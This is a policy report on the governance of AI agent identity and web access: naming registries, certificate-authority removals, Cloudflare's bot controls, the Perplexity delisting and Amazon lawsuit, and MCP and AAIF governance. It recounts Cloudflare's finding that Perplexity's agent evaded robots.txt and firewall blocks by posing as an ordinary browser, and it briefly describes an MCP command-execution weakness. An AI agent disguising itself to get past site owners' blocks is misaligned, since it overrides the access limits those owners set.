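### What the sponsors stand to gain

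Most of the main sponsors sell something that the new systems would make more useful. GoDaddy sells domain names, DigiCert sells certificates, and Drake works for 1id.com, which has implemented the chip-based registry. Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, promotes ANS in the Fortune article *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, and the article discloses that GoDaddy contributed to it. GoDaddy also gives its own customers a small advantage by automating the check on domains registered with GoDaddy, while owners of other domains have to add a DNS record (*ANS Developer Documentation*).

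The designs have strengths despite these interests. Registrars and certificate issuers have decades of experience in checking who controls a name, and a company can put many agents under one domain without buying more domains. But the interests may encourage sponsors to exaggerate how much the designs are needed. Courtney and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act and work at NIST point towards mandatory, verifiable identities for agents. The provision they cite requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, which a company can do without registering its agents anywhere.

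### How browser makers removed Symantec and Entrust

Web certificates show how private bodies handle an issuer they no longer trust. A browser accepts a website's certificate only if it can trace it to an issuer on an approved list. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, the nonprofit-owned maker of Firefox, each keep such a list. When one of them removes an issuer, visitors to websites with that issuer's certificates see a security warning, so few customers will keep buying the certificates. ANS would need similar lists, because each hotel or airline has to know which registration authorities to trust.

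In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate issuers, had issued certificates for google.com without permission. On 23 March 2017 Google's Chrome team proposed withdrawing trust in stages from all of Symantec's existing certificates. It said that Symantec had failed to supervise partners who could issue certificates in its name, and that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec called these statements "exaggerated and misleading". It put the number of faulty certificates at 127, said they had harmed no consumers, and complained that Google had singled it out.

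The two sides and many outsiders argued in public for four months. In July 2017, Google settled on a timetable that would have let Symantec keep selling certificates if another company ran the technical work, but Symantec sold the business to DigiCert instead. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October, about nineteen months after the first proposal.

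Entrust had less time. Google announced on 27 June 2024 that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates issued after 31 October, a date it later moved to 11 November. Certificates issued earlier would keep working until they expired. Google cited a pattern of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Mozilla had asked Entrust in May to account for a series of incidents and found the answers inadequate. At the end of July, it announced its own cut-off date of 30 November.

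One of those incidents involved about 26,000 certificates that lacked a required link to Entrust's policies. Entrust at first declined to revoke them because the omission put nobody at risk and sudden revocation would have disrupted its customers. It later attributed the errors to a misreading of the rules and called Google's decision disappointing. The browser makers thought that an issuer which decides for itself which rules matter may also hesitate in a real emergency. Their fear was reasonable, although Entrust was right that its customers would have suffered for a harmless mistake. Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo, in early 2025.

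Both companies received some elements of due process from this private system. They were given detailed reasons, could answer in public and had months before the penalty took full effect. Symantec's objections also came before Google had settled its plan. Website owners, who had done nothing wrong, had time to find another issuer. But Google wrote the charges, judged the replies and imposed the penalty. It had announced its own certificate authority two months before it moved against Symantec, which gave it at least the appearance of a conflict of interest. Mozilla agreed with Google in both cases, which makes bias a less likely explanation. Neither company could appeal to an independent body, and winning over one browser maker would have helped little while Chrome still refused its certificates.

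Governments can restrict browser makers' power to choose which certificate issuers to trust. A 2024 EU regulation requires browsers to recognise one class of certificates from government-supervised issuers, though it lets them take precautions after a security breach. Browser makers and many security researchers opposed the rule because it could force browsers to trust an issuer they considered unsafe. Their objection is reasonable, since a bad issuer can endanger people in every country.

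The months of notice suited large issuers with many innocent customers, but would be too long for a single agent caught stealing or a registration authority whose keys criminals had copied. An agent identity system could still adopt the practice of publishing the evidence and leaving earlier certificates in force when they pose no danger. Its rules would also have to specify who maintains the list of trusted registration authorities. In ANS's first phase, the developer software installs the root certificate of one initial registration authority, and is later meant to download a list of all compliant authorities. Whoever maintains that list will have some of the power that browser makers have now.

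### Privacy and the cost of being identifiable

Critics of agent identity have a strong case on privacy. If a traveller's personal agent presents the same identifier to an airline, a pharmacy and a newspaper, the three can combine what they know, even if the traveller never gave any of them a name. A fixed identifier would be harder to get rid of than the cookies websites use to track browsers, and Drake's is permanent. An activist or a journalist's source might reasonably decide not to use an agent at all.

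Neither ANS nor Drake's registry requires an agent to show a human name. Basic ANS registration requires only a domain, and registrars now mostly hide domain owners' details. Drake keeps names and contact details out of the central record. These designs address the concern about creating a new WHOIS better than the concern about tracking. Courtney and colleagues say that protecting the privacy of lookups is not the registration authority's job and recommend that directories do it. Their log would also publicly record each software version a company registers, which would let competitors follow its releases. Companies can run a private copy of the system, but strangers could not use that copy to check the companies' agents.

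Anonymity also has drawbacks, as WorkOS discovered. A compromise would let an agent use different identifiers with different services while a trusted party kept a record of who operates it, much as the Agent Community proposes for .agent. This would raise the same question of who decides when to reveal the operator.

Small developers have a different complaint, that websites may not accept the identities they can afford. A domain costs little, ANS's software reduces each new registration to a single command, and Drake requires registrars to offer a basic identity for free. But an outside security audit, which can raise an agent's score in ANS, may cost a two-person project more than it earns. In Drake's system, someone who buys a second-hand computer may find that its chip is already tied to somebody else's identity, and have to buy a security token or accept a lower level.

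Supporters can reply that a known identity helps small developers most, because nobody has heard of them, and that several scoring companies would compete. Competition would help only if websites relied on different scores. Websites could also ask for only as much identification as a transaction requires. An agent that reads a hotel's opening hours needs no identity, while one that pays a €400 deposit should at least be traceable to someone the hotel can find.

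## Cloudflare and the control of agents' access to websites

A hotel that wants to know whose agent is visiting its website will rarely check for itself. Many websites leave this to Cloudflare, an American company that runs a service called a reverse proxy. Site owners who sign up route their traffic through Cloudflare's servers, which can answer a request from a stored copy of the page, pass it on to the site, ask the visitor to prove they are human, or refuse the request. On 16 July 2026, 23.9 per cent of all websites used Cloudflare's reverse proxy, as did 83.9 per cent of the websites with a reverse proxy the survey could identify, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026). Among the thousand most popular of those websites with an identifiable reverse proxy, Cloudflare's share was 63.4 per cent in March, according to W3Techs' *Usage of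 Cloudflare as reverse proxy service broken down by ranking* (2026).

Cloudflare's authority to decide which agents may visit these websites comes from site owners, who accept its terms and can change its settings. No legislature asked it to take this role. The companies that run agents usually have no agreement with Cloudflare, yet one of its decisions can affect them on almost a quarter of the web.

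### How Cloudflare recognises automated visitors

The oldest control is robots.txt, a text file in which a site owner lists which automated visitors should stay away from which pages. Under the IETF's 2022 standard, these rules are requests rather than access control, so a crawler (a program that collects web pages in bulk) can ignore them. In August 2026 the measurement company TollBit found that 15 per cent of AI page fetchers in Europe had reached disallowed pages, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026).

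Cloudflare can enforce a site's robots.txt rules, which are otherwise voluntary. Since December 2024 it has offered to convert them into firewall rules, which stop a request before it reaches the site. To apply them, Cloudflare has to identify the sender of each request. Most bots include a short label called a user-agent, but anyone can copy a label, so Cloudflare also looks at evidence such as the network address and the pattern of requests. This is partly guesswork, because an agent working inside a traveller's own browser can look almost exactly like the traveller, and a legitimate bot on a shared network can look like an attacker.

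Cloudflare keeps a list of "verified" bots to reduce the guesswork. Until July 2026, its basic bot protection let every verified bot through and blocked the rest. Verified bots now get in only if the site owner allows their category, as Cloudflare explained in *Your site, your rules* (2026), and unverified bots are still blocked by default.

Signed requests are harder to fake than labels, which anyone can copy. Under a method called Web Bot Auth, the operator signs each request its bot sends with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which Cloudflare uses to check the signature. In August 2025 Cloudflare used the method to create a class of "signed agents". Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes these as agents that are directed by end users, run on a platform that signs their requests, and comply with a separate policy. As with the naming systems, a signature is not evidence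 that an agent behaves well.

It may not identify the person responsible either. A hotel might trust the company that runs an agent service but not everyone who uses it. Cloudflare is testing a way for operators to pass on information about the user behind each request, so the hotel could apply its rules to that user. Cloudflare concedes that this may not work beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable", and that small sources of traffic need privacy.

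### Getting onto the list and losing a place on it

Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires bots to identify themselves reliably and behave well. They can identify themselves through a signature, a published list of network addresses with a stable label, or a similar check. Behaving well means obeying robots.txt, keeping to a reasonable rate of requests, and not evading site owners' preferences or attacking their sites. An earlier version, Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy*, also required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, which a two-person project could hardly have met before it had customers.

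An operator applies through a form and can follow its progress online. If Cloudflare rejects the application, the page does not show the reason, and the operator has to ask customer support. Cloudflare can remove a listed bot if, for example:

- the operator adds network addresses that other services share;
- an attacker takes over the bot's addresses;
- the operator leaves a security flaw unpatched;
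- the bot's traffic does not match its stated purpose;
- an AI crawler ignores the delay a site has requested between visits.

In July 2026 Cloudflare said that a bot would lose its verified status if it abused a site's stated limits on reusing content. Bots that reproduce content in full cannot be verified.

Most of these grounds are factual, so an outside reviewer could decide them quickly. But the published conditions provide no warning before removal, no deadline for an answer, and no appeal to anyone outside Cloudflare. ICANN gives a registry thirty days to fix a breach. That would be far too long if criminals had taken over a bot's addresses, but reasonable if an operator had mislabelled its bot's purpose.

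### How the default rules changed

Cloudflare made its first big change on 1 July 2025, when it began blocking AI crawlers by default on new websites. Previously, owners had to ask for a block. Websites had long let search engines copy their pages because they got visitors in return, and Cloudflare argued that AI companies were taking the pages and sending almost no visitors back. Its later figures, reported by PPC Land, ranged from 118 to nearly 50,000 crawls per visitor sent back, depending on the operator. Publishers welcomed the change. Roger Lynch, chief executive of Condé Nast, called it "a game-changer for publishers" in Cloudflare's announcement.

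On the same day, Cloudflare opened a trial of paid crawling. A site could answer a crawler with a standard "payment required" code, and the crawler could pay or leave. The Next Web (2026) reported that a year later Cloudflare switched to paying publishers when their content contributes to an AI answer, with the AI search firms Ceramic.ai and You.com as early partners. Because Cloudflare both blocks AI companies and runs a system through which they can pay, it has a commercial reason to make blocking common, even though many of its customers want the blocks.

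In July 2026 Cloudflare divided AI traffic into three categories that site owners could control separately. Search covers crawlers that index pages to answer questions later, Training covers crawlers that collect material for AI models, and Agent covers software acting for a person in real time, such as ChatGPT fetching a page or Claude operating a browser. Cloudflare planned to start blocking Training and Agent traffic by default on 15 September, for new domains and only on pages with advertisements. It reasoned that an advertisement shows the owner wants a human to see the page. A hotel with advertisements on its room pages could then have turned away the Lisbon traveller's agent without choosing to. A site owner's guide, *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults*, warned that live AI answers would be off on those pages "unless you opt back in".

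The same plan would have affected Google, Apple and Microsoft, which each use one crawler for both search and training. Cloudflare said it would apply the strictest relevant rule to such crawlers, so a site that blocked training would also have blocked Googlebot and risked disappearing from Google's results.

Cloudflare retreated from this in two steps. On 21 August it announced that a mixed crawler could keep its search access to sites that refused training if its operator met four conditions. The operator had to respect a no-training request in robots.txt, let site owners opt out of AI summaries, show them which of their pages it had made available for training, and demonstrate publicly that refusing training did not harm a site's search results. Cloudflare also softened the defaults, so that new customers who said they relied on advertising would start with training disallowed and other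 new customers would start with no restrictions. This change seems to have removed the default block on agents, although PPC Land's timeline still lists the block as starting on 15 September.

On 15 September Cloudflare labelled the crawlers of all three companies "Accountable" and added a setting that asks them not to train on a site but lets them index it. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) calls the result a shared model with the three companies. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reports that Microsoft does not expect to read the new robots.txt rule until early 2027. In August, PPC Land found no major operator offering the page-by-page reporting on training that Cloudflare wanted.

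The compromise probably suits most site owners. Rijo reports that 17 per cent of Cloudflare's sites block training, while fewer than 1 per cent block search. But the compromise treats companies that separated their crawlers less favourably than those that did not. The new setting stops the training crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI at Cloudflare's servers, whereas Google's crawler still collects the page and the owner has to trust Google not to train on it. Google, Apple and Microsoft could negotiate because websites need their search traffic. A small developer whose agent Cloudflare rejects can only fill in a form or write to a support address.

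### Why Cloudflare delisted Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, fetches web pages to answer its users' questions. In 2025 some Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity was still reading their sites after they had blocked it in robots.txt and with firewall rules. Cloudflare tested this by setting up new, unlisted domains. According to The Decoder's *Cloudflare accuses Perplexity of secretly crawling sites despite explicit blocks*, Cloudflare told all bots to stay away in robots.txt and used firewall rules to block Perplexity's two declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Perplexity could still describe the sites' contents when Cloudflare asked about them.

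In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (4 August 2025), Cloudflare accused Perplexity of changing its label and network addresses to hide its crawling, including by posing as an ordinary browser. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from the verified list and added measures to block the undeclared traffic.

According to The Verge Today's *Perplexity stealth crawling cloudflare ai bots report*, Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had "confused" its traffic with 3 to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers for AI agents and that Perplexity used only occasionally. It also argued that an assistant acting for a user is not a crawler, because it acts only when someone makes a request and fetches only what that request needs.

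The test is fairly good evidence against the first answer. Nobody had linked to the new domains, so Perplexity's description of them must have come from a visit that got past the blocks, whether Perplexity made it directly or through a supplier. But a handful of test sites cannot establish who sent millions of requests to other sites, so Perplexity might have evaded the blocks and still have been right that Cloudflare overstated the scale of the evasion.

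Perplexity had a better case on the second point. If a traveller may open a hotel's page in any browser, it is not obvious why the hotel should have a say when the traveller asks software to read the page instead. The hotel can reply that an assistant skips its advertisements and may send many more requests than a person would. The robots.txt standard covers "automatic clients known as crawlers", which leaves unclear whether it applies to an assistant acting for a user. But the owners had blocked Perplexity-User by name, and even if they should have let it in, that would not excuse disguising it.

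Other companies have since moved towards Perplexity's position. In December 2025 OpenAI removed a promise to obey robots.txt from its description of the bot that fetches pages for ChatGPT users, on the grounds that user-initiated fetches are not automated crawling. Cloudflare now also classifies agents separately from crawlers, but lets website owners decide whether to admit them. In October 2026 its documentation still gave Perplexity-User as an example in an old list of bot types, but that does not establish that Cloudflare has verified Perplexity again.

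Cloudflare does not appear to have offered Perplexity a hearing before it imposed the penalty. It published the accusation and the delisting together, and Perplexity's reply reached the press by the next day. When Google moved against Symantec's certificates, by contrast, the two sides argued for four months before Google settled its plan. Cloudflare did publish its reasons and method, which gave outsiders something to check. It could also defend immediate blocking, because its customers had already refused this traffic. The delisting was less urgent, and Cloudflare could have made it provisional while an independent party examined the claim about BrowserBase. An independent review would have been especially useful because Cloudflare had started selling AI companies access only a month earlier.

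### Amazon's lawsuit over the same kind of agent

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California over a different product, the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. A customer could ask the assistant to find and buy something on Amazon, and it would use the customer's password-protected account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products would not be welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant so that Amazon could recognise and block it.

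Amazon relied on the federal computer misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and on a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while a case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had allowed. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

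On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed because the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, with Perplexity's help. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for moving around the site. It therefore "cannot operate wholly independently", in the words of the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the decision the first by a federal appeals court on how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

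The court also thought that the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Two civil liberties groups, the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union, had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless" in a filing quoted by Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The ruling ended the injunction, but the lawsuit can continue in the trial court.

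| | Cloudflare's delisting | Amazon's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Cloudflare | A trial judge, then an appeals court |
| Chance to answer beforehand | None that either company has made public | Yes, in court |
| Reasons | A public post describing the test | Written rulings |
| Appeal | None in the published conditions | Perplexity appealed and won |
| Speed | Penalty announced with the accusation | Four months to the injunction, five more to its reversal |
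| Websites affected | Potentially every site that uses Cloudflare | Amazon's store |

The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because Cloudflare was enforcing its customers' refusal to admit a bot, while the Ninth Circuit was deciding whether Perplexity had probably broken a law against computer intrusion. The court did not order Amazon to serve the assistant, and Amazon can still try to detect and block it. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes too far in concluding that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar". Retail Insight Network reports that the judges confined their ruling to the facts before them and left open whether an agent's maker could be liable on other legal grounds.

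Retailers will probably depend more on private screening as a result, because a company that cannot easily get a court to keep an agent out has more reason to pay someone who can recognise and block it. An operator in Perplexity's position would then face a screening company's decision, made with far fewer safeguards than the court decision Perplexity won.

### Is Cloudflare a gatekeeper?

The Agent Community, which wants to run the .agent domain, objects to Cloudflare's power over agents. In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, it accepts that signatures work and are useful to Cloudflare's customers, but it criticises the programme that turns a signature into a widely trusted pass as "centralized and curated". Operators have to apply, satisfy Cloudflare's policy and generate enough traffic, and they can drop off the list if their traffic goes quiet. The group calls this quality control for paying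 customers and gatekeeping for everyone else. That description is fair, although the group has a competing identity project to promote.

Cloudflare's usual answer is that site owners decide. They can allow or block each category, write rules for a particular bot, or turn the protection off, and the free plan includes the main settings. This distinguishes Cloudflare from ICANN, since the bakery in Lyon cannot opt out of an ICANN policy it dislikes.

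But many owners never change a default, and few know enough about bots to judge one. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, objects that Cloudflare now writes new customers' robots.txt files unless they decline, using three settings that don't allow a different policy for each crawler. A bad default can also reduce a site's traffic. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost roughly 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Owners also rely on Cloudflare to classify bots correctly. If Cloudflare mistakes an agent for an attack, the agent can't reach a hotel's website even if the hotel allows agents.

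Website owners who dislike Cloudflare can stop using it. At the end of 2025 about three-quarters of websites used none of the reverse proxies that W3Techs (2025) tracks, so a website can exist without one. Owners can also move to an established competitor, although Amazon CloudFront served only 1.6 per cent of websites, Fastly 0.9 per cent and Akamai 0.8 per cent. Moving takes some work and may mean losing a free service, but it is much easier than leaving .com.

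The agent's operator cannot switch providers itself and would have to persuade many unrelated websites to switch. Cloudflare has described losing trusted status across more than 20 per cent of web domains as "a deterrent with teeth". It can't easily use that power to discipline bots while maintaining that each website decides for itself. Still, a delisted agent can reach most of the web, and any Cloudflare customer can choose to let it in. A domain removed from the root zone has no comparable alternative.

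Cloudflare has also proposed an open format for lists of trusted bots. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* reports that anyone could publish such a list and websites could choose which to use. An operator that Cloudflare had rejected could then rely on another list. This would help only if many websites used other lists, and Cloudflare's customers have a reason to keep the one built into their service. Cloudflare also runs a platform on which developers build agents and has a seat at the foundation that houses MCP, so it has several ways to make its own approach the norm.

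### Shared standards and competition law

Two IETF working groups could make websites less dependent on Cloudflare's definitions. One of them, Web Bot Auth, is working on a common format for signed requests, so that any website or screening company could check a signature in the same way. The group is not meant to decide which bots deserve trust, so others would still have to choose which list of trusted bots to use.

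The AI Preferences group is developing a common vocabulary for owners to state how AI companies may use their content, either in robots.txt or alongside the page itself. The group missed its August 2025 target. Agreement is difficult because companies that answer questions from live web pages and companies that train models want the boundaries in different places. It is unclear whether either group has since completed a standard.

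In September 2025, Cloudflare introduced its own set of signals for search, AI input and training without waiting for the IETF. More than 3.8 million domains were already using its service to refuse training (Cloudflare, 2025). In July 2026, it began testing another signal for how much of a page a bot may reuse, and added a preference to the files of customers who already used the service. The IETF can still choose different terms, but by then millions of websites will have used Cloudflare's.

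Competition authorities have so far concentrated on Google. On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority used a 2024 statute to impose a binding requirement on how Google treats publishers. That day Google began testing a control that lets a whole website opt out of AI summaries. The main obligations were due to take legal force on 3 December, and controls for individual pages are due in March 2027. Cloudflare then made an opt-out from AI summaries one of its conditions for mixed crawlers, extending a similar demand to companies the regulator had not addressed.

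No competition authority appears to have ruled on Cloudflare's own control over agents. An authority that investigated would first have to define the market. Cloudflare serves more than four-fifths of the websites that use a known reverse proxy but less than a quarter of all websites, so it would be much harder to call the company dominant if the market included all websites.

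## Who controls the Model Context Protocol

Even if Cloudflare admits the traveller's agent to a hotel's website, the agent still has to navigate pages designed for people. The hotel can make this easier by running an MCP server, a small program that offers agents a list of tools such as "search rooms" and "book room". MCP defines the messages that pass between the agent and the server. Before Anthropic released it in November 2024, developers often wrote a separate connector for each pairing of AI application and service. Connecting ten applications to a hundred services could take a thousand connectors. With a common format, each application and each service has to support it only once, which makes 110 implementations.

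OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025. That December, Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund within the Linux Foundation, which has since taken on ANS. Eight companies are entitled to eight of the nine seats on the AAIF's board. The protocol has separate management, in which two people have the final say.

### How a message format affects what agents do

MCP affects conduct by specifying what messages contain, not by listing forbidden actions. The contents of messages determine what other people can see, check and refuse. A booking might go as follows under the version released on 28 July 2026, which Model Context Protocol (2026) described before its release.

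1. The agent's software asks the hotel's server which tools it offers. The server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, according to the project blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), so the software can treat "book room" more cautiously than "search rooms". A dishonest server could use the wrong label.
2. If the server is restricted, the agent's software obtains permission through OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons. It must check who issued the permission, which makes it harder for an attacker to substitute one login service for another.
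3. The software sends a request that names the tool and gives the dates. It must repeat the tool's name in a header outside the main message, and the server rejects the request if the two disagree. A company can therefore block "book room" and allow "search rooms" without reading the rest of the message.
4. If the server needs the traveller to confirm the price, it returns a question, and the software repeats the request with the answer attached. The server may ask only while it is handling a request, so travellers should not get questions about things that neither they nor their agents started.
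5. The request can carry a tracking code in a standard form, which lets the companies involved reconstruct afterwards which action led to which.

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), Clare Liguori, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) engineer who helps run MCP, calls the protocol a "control point" where companies can "restrict what agents can do". Companies impose the restrictions themselves, but MCP's common format makes them much easier to apply.

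The people who write the MCP specification also decide which protections to leave to others. The specification requires users' consent for all access to their data, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that it relies on application developers and users to ensure this. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits passed start-up commands to the operating system without checking them. An attacker who could change an application's settings might therefore run any program. One proposed fix would have limited applications to starting verified servers. Anthropic replied that passing the commands unchecked was not a flaw in MCP, which assumes that the settings are trustworthy, and that application developers should provide the safeguards.

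There was a practical reason to refuse the fix, which would have stopped every existing server of that type from starting in the usual way. But the refusal came from Anthropic four months after it donated the protocol, and the maintainers then wrote the same position into MCP's security policy.

In the July release, the maintainers also marked MCP's built-in logging feature for eventual removal and directed developers to a separate standard, OpenTelemetry. The Agentic AI Foundation welcomed this as "MCP narrowing its responsibilities". The old feature will work for at least another year, and a specialised standard may well produce better records. Still, the maintainers decided whether logging would be part of the common format.

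### How fast MCP spread

Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, about fifteen months after the protocol launched. The internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of connected computers. Bucknall and colleagues put the number of MCP tools at more than 170,000.

Agentic AI Foundation reported more than 110 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits in the spring, and by July the figure was nearly half a billion, according to the release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026). These figures overstate how many people chose MCP, because OpenAI's kit for building agents and LangChain, a popular programming library, both include it automatically. Many servers may also see little use. Prashanth Subrahmanyam of Google said that only about 2 per cent of the connections that software opened led to a tool being used,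 according to Agentic AI Foundation's *56 things we learned from MCP Dev Summit Bengaluru*.

But automatic inclusion also helps explain MCP's influence. A developer who installs OpenAI's kit gets MCP without having to compare it with alternatives, and each installation gives hotels and other services another reason to support it.

### The two lead maintainers

MCP's maintainers approve changes to it. The two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision and appoint or remove the six core maintainers, who vote on changes to the specification. Under MCP's current published rules, the lead role is "held for life". Open-source programmers call someone in such a role a "benevolent dictator for life".

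Lead maintainers can still resign. Justin Spahr-Summers, who invented MCP with Soria Parra, has stepped down, and Model Context Protocol (2026) announced Delimarsky's appointment in April. If one lead leaves, the other chooses the successor. The core maintainers choose only if both leads have left. Nobody can remove a lead maintainer for making bad decisions, although the core maintainers can declare one unable to continue.

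Bucknall and colleagues, who checked the rules in early October, conclude that only the project's two leads can decide to make it more accountable. This slightly overstates the leads' power. According to the Model Context Protocol's governance page, only the leads can propose a change to the governance rules, but two-thirds of the core maintainers and a Linux Foundation company must approve it. The leads therefore cannot easily extend their own powers, but they can prevent a vote on reducing those powers and replace core maintainers who disagree with them. By early December, the rules for each role had new wording, but the same eight people were in charge and the leads kept the same powers.

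Soria Parra (2025) wrote the rule on amendments in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, a proposal dated 5 December 2025, four days before the AAIF launched. The proposal says that letting any maintainer propose amendments could make the project unstable, and that electing new leads might be disruptive and slow. It also rejects a 30-day comment period as excessive and sets a minimum of five days. Five days might be enough for people who work on MCP every week, but it gives a small company that merely depends on the protocol very little time to notice a proposal and respond.

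Maintainers serve as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. Soria Parra (2025) argued in *Model Context Protocol Governance* that this would stop any one organisation from capturing the project. Under this rule, a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the role. But in October all eight leaders worked for companies at the top level of the AAIF, so the rule has not made the leadership independent of those companies.

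Anyone can report a problem or join a discussion, and people who contribute regularly for a few months can become members with the right to submit changes to the specification. An earlier version of Model Context Protocol's *Contributor Ladder* allows a contributor who loses an argument with a maintainer to appeal to a core maintainer and then to a lead, with a target of seven business days. In a dispute within a working group, the core maintainer who decides it must not work for the same organisation as anyone involved. This helps guard against conflicts of interest, but it does not apply to vetoes by the leads, who are expected to explain their reasoning publicly.

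### Who has a seat at the AAIF

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) sells membership at several levels. A platinum member pays $350,000 a year, or $370,000 if it does not already belong to the Linux Foundation, and gets a guaranteed board seat. The charter allows no more than eight platinum members, and AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have held all eight places since the launch. On 22 October the AAIF's membership page still listed platinum membership as unavailable.

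Gold members pay at least $200,000 each and together elect one board member, currently from Shopify. Silver members pay $5,000 to $95,000, depending on their size, and have no board seat. Nonprofits, universities and government bodies can join for free as associate members, also without a board seat. The AAIF had 247 member organisations in August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

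At least twenty companies have joined as gold members, including JPMorgan Chase, Huawei and Visa. At the listed fees, they would together pay at least $4 million a year for one seat, while the eight platinum members pay about $2.8 million for eight seats. Money alone therefore does not explain who has influence, since a company willing to pay the platinum fee today could not buy a seat.

The charter also gives each platinum member that has donated a project a three-year veto over changes to the charter, new rules, new projects and any increase in the number of platinum members. Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this veto. It is unclear whether Google also gained this veto when Agent2Agent, a protocol it created, joined in August 2026. If the three years began at the launch, the vetoes will last until December 2028.

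Donors have a legitimate reason for wanting temporary protection, because they might not hand over a valuable project if newcomers could immediately change the terms. But until the vetoes expire, any one of the three companies can keep competitors out of the top level.

The Agentic AI Foundation's governing board controls the budget, publicity and the admission of new projects, but it does not write MCP's specification. The foundation and MCP are connected mainly through people who have roles in both. An MCP lead maintainer chairs the foundation's technical committee, where only platinum members have seats, one each. Nick Cooper of OpenAI is an MCP core maintainer and is also listed on the governing board. Soria Parra said in April that "little has actually changed" in MCP's governance since the donation, except that the maintainers now hear more from companies that use MCP.

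David Nalley, the board's chair and an AWS director, presents the AAIF as a safeguard against control by a few companies. Its technical meetings are recorded and open to observers, and *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) describes the gold seat as evidence of "inclusive, community-driven governance". Members at every level can join working groups, such as those on identity and security. Silver members can now chair these groups, whereas in February only platinum and gold members did. Smaller companies can therefore influence proposals, but their role is closer to consultation than to a share in the decision.

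Two other Linux Foundation funds give smaller members more seats. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, and the PyTorch Foundation hosts a widely used machine learning toolkit. The table is based on the comparison by Bucknall and colleagues.

| | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum board seats | One per member, with at most eight members | One per member, with no cap on members | One per member, with no cap on members |
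| Gold board seats | One in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Silver board seats | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Other board seats | None | Two committee chairs and two elected programmers | One for associate members and one for the technical council |
| Control of the main project | MCP's leads serve for life, and nobody can vote them out | Active contributors elect Kubernetes' seven-member steering committee for two-year terms | A supermajority of PyTorch's core maintainers can remove the lead |

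Large companies can buy board seats in all three funds, so the CNCF and PyTorch are not models of equality. But the CNCF's charter commits it to avoiding "pay-to-play" decisions and reserves a separate committee for organisations that use its software without selling it. A similar committee at the AAIF could represent hotels and banks that depend on MCP but have no stake in which AI company does best. PyTorch is the more useful comparison for MCP because it also follows the "benevolent dictator for life" model but lets its core maintainers vote the lead out.

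### How the IETF chooses its leaders

The IETF has no members and sells no seats. Anyone can join a working group, and everyone formally takes part as an individual. In 1992 the computer scientist David Clark described the culture as "We reject: kings, presidents and voting." Groups decide by "rough consensus", which means the chair looks for broad agreement and makes sure the group has dealt with serious objections. A proposal can pass even if a few people still disagree. Participants sometimes hum to show how much support a proposal has.

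The IETF needs leaders to approve standards and set its technical direction. A nominating committee appoints most of them, and its ten voting members are volunteers drawn at random. One way to qualify for the draw is to attend three of the last five IETF meetings. The committee changes every year, and most leaders serve two-year terms. If twenty qualified participants sign a petition, the IETF sets up another randomly drawn committee, which can dismiss a leader by a three-quarters vote.

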